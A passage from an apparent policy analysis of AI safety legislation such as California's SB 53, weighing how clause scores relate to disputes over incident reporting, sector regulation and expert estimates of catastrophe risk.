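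Arnold and Llerena think that existing laws fail to prepare governments for events like the July breach and that most incidents will go unreported. They want broader duties, while R Street wants fewer. The two sides could accept the same low score for the incident clause and draw opposite conclusions from it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* values SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later and better laws, a benefit that the scores mostly leave out. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. On this view, a transparency report that prevents nothing in 2026 could still be valuable if it persuades legislators to require outside testing in 2028. The scoring method treats such a benefit as indirect because no law requires the legislators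 to act. This is defensible, but it will undervalue SB 53 if Carnegie's argument is right.

Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports under the law, and another has joined Anthropic, which must obey it. These connections give them relevant knowledge, but they are also a reason not to treat published opinion as a neutral check on the scores.

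A related dispute is how much lawmakers should focus on the industries that use AI. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in those industries is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. Hung and colleagues offer some support, finding that federal AI documents cover finance and health care less than public administration or national security, although experts consider the first two highly vulnerable. The coverage grade conflicts with Howell's position, because a clause that binds only banks or hospitals scores 0 however much it does to stop a failure from spreading. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the main responsibility on general-purpose AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, which is closer to the assumption behind the scores.

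Only experience can settle these disputes. Illinois's audits could help from 2028 if they show whether companies with published frameworks change their behaviour. Bullock's objection to federal preemption rests partly on laws that states have not yet passed, and scoring existing clauses can't predict those laws.

### Disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is

Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, from 24 types of risk between late 2025 and late 2030. Assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24 types. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, five types stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

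Those averages are opinions about events with no track record, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not calibrated frequencies. The respondents thought AI risk important enough to answer three rounds of questions about it, so they may also be more worried than other specialists. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts disagree on the probability. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is also far higher than California's, and smaller disasters are presumably more likely.

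The scores don't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a clause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by 1% in relative terms. If the chance is 20%, the clause prevents 2,000 deaths on average. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents 10. The clause would get the same score in both cases, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the law was worth passing.
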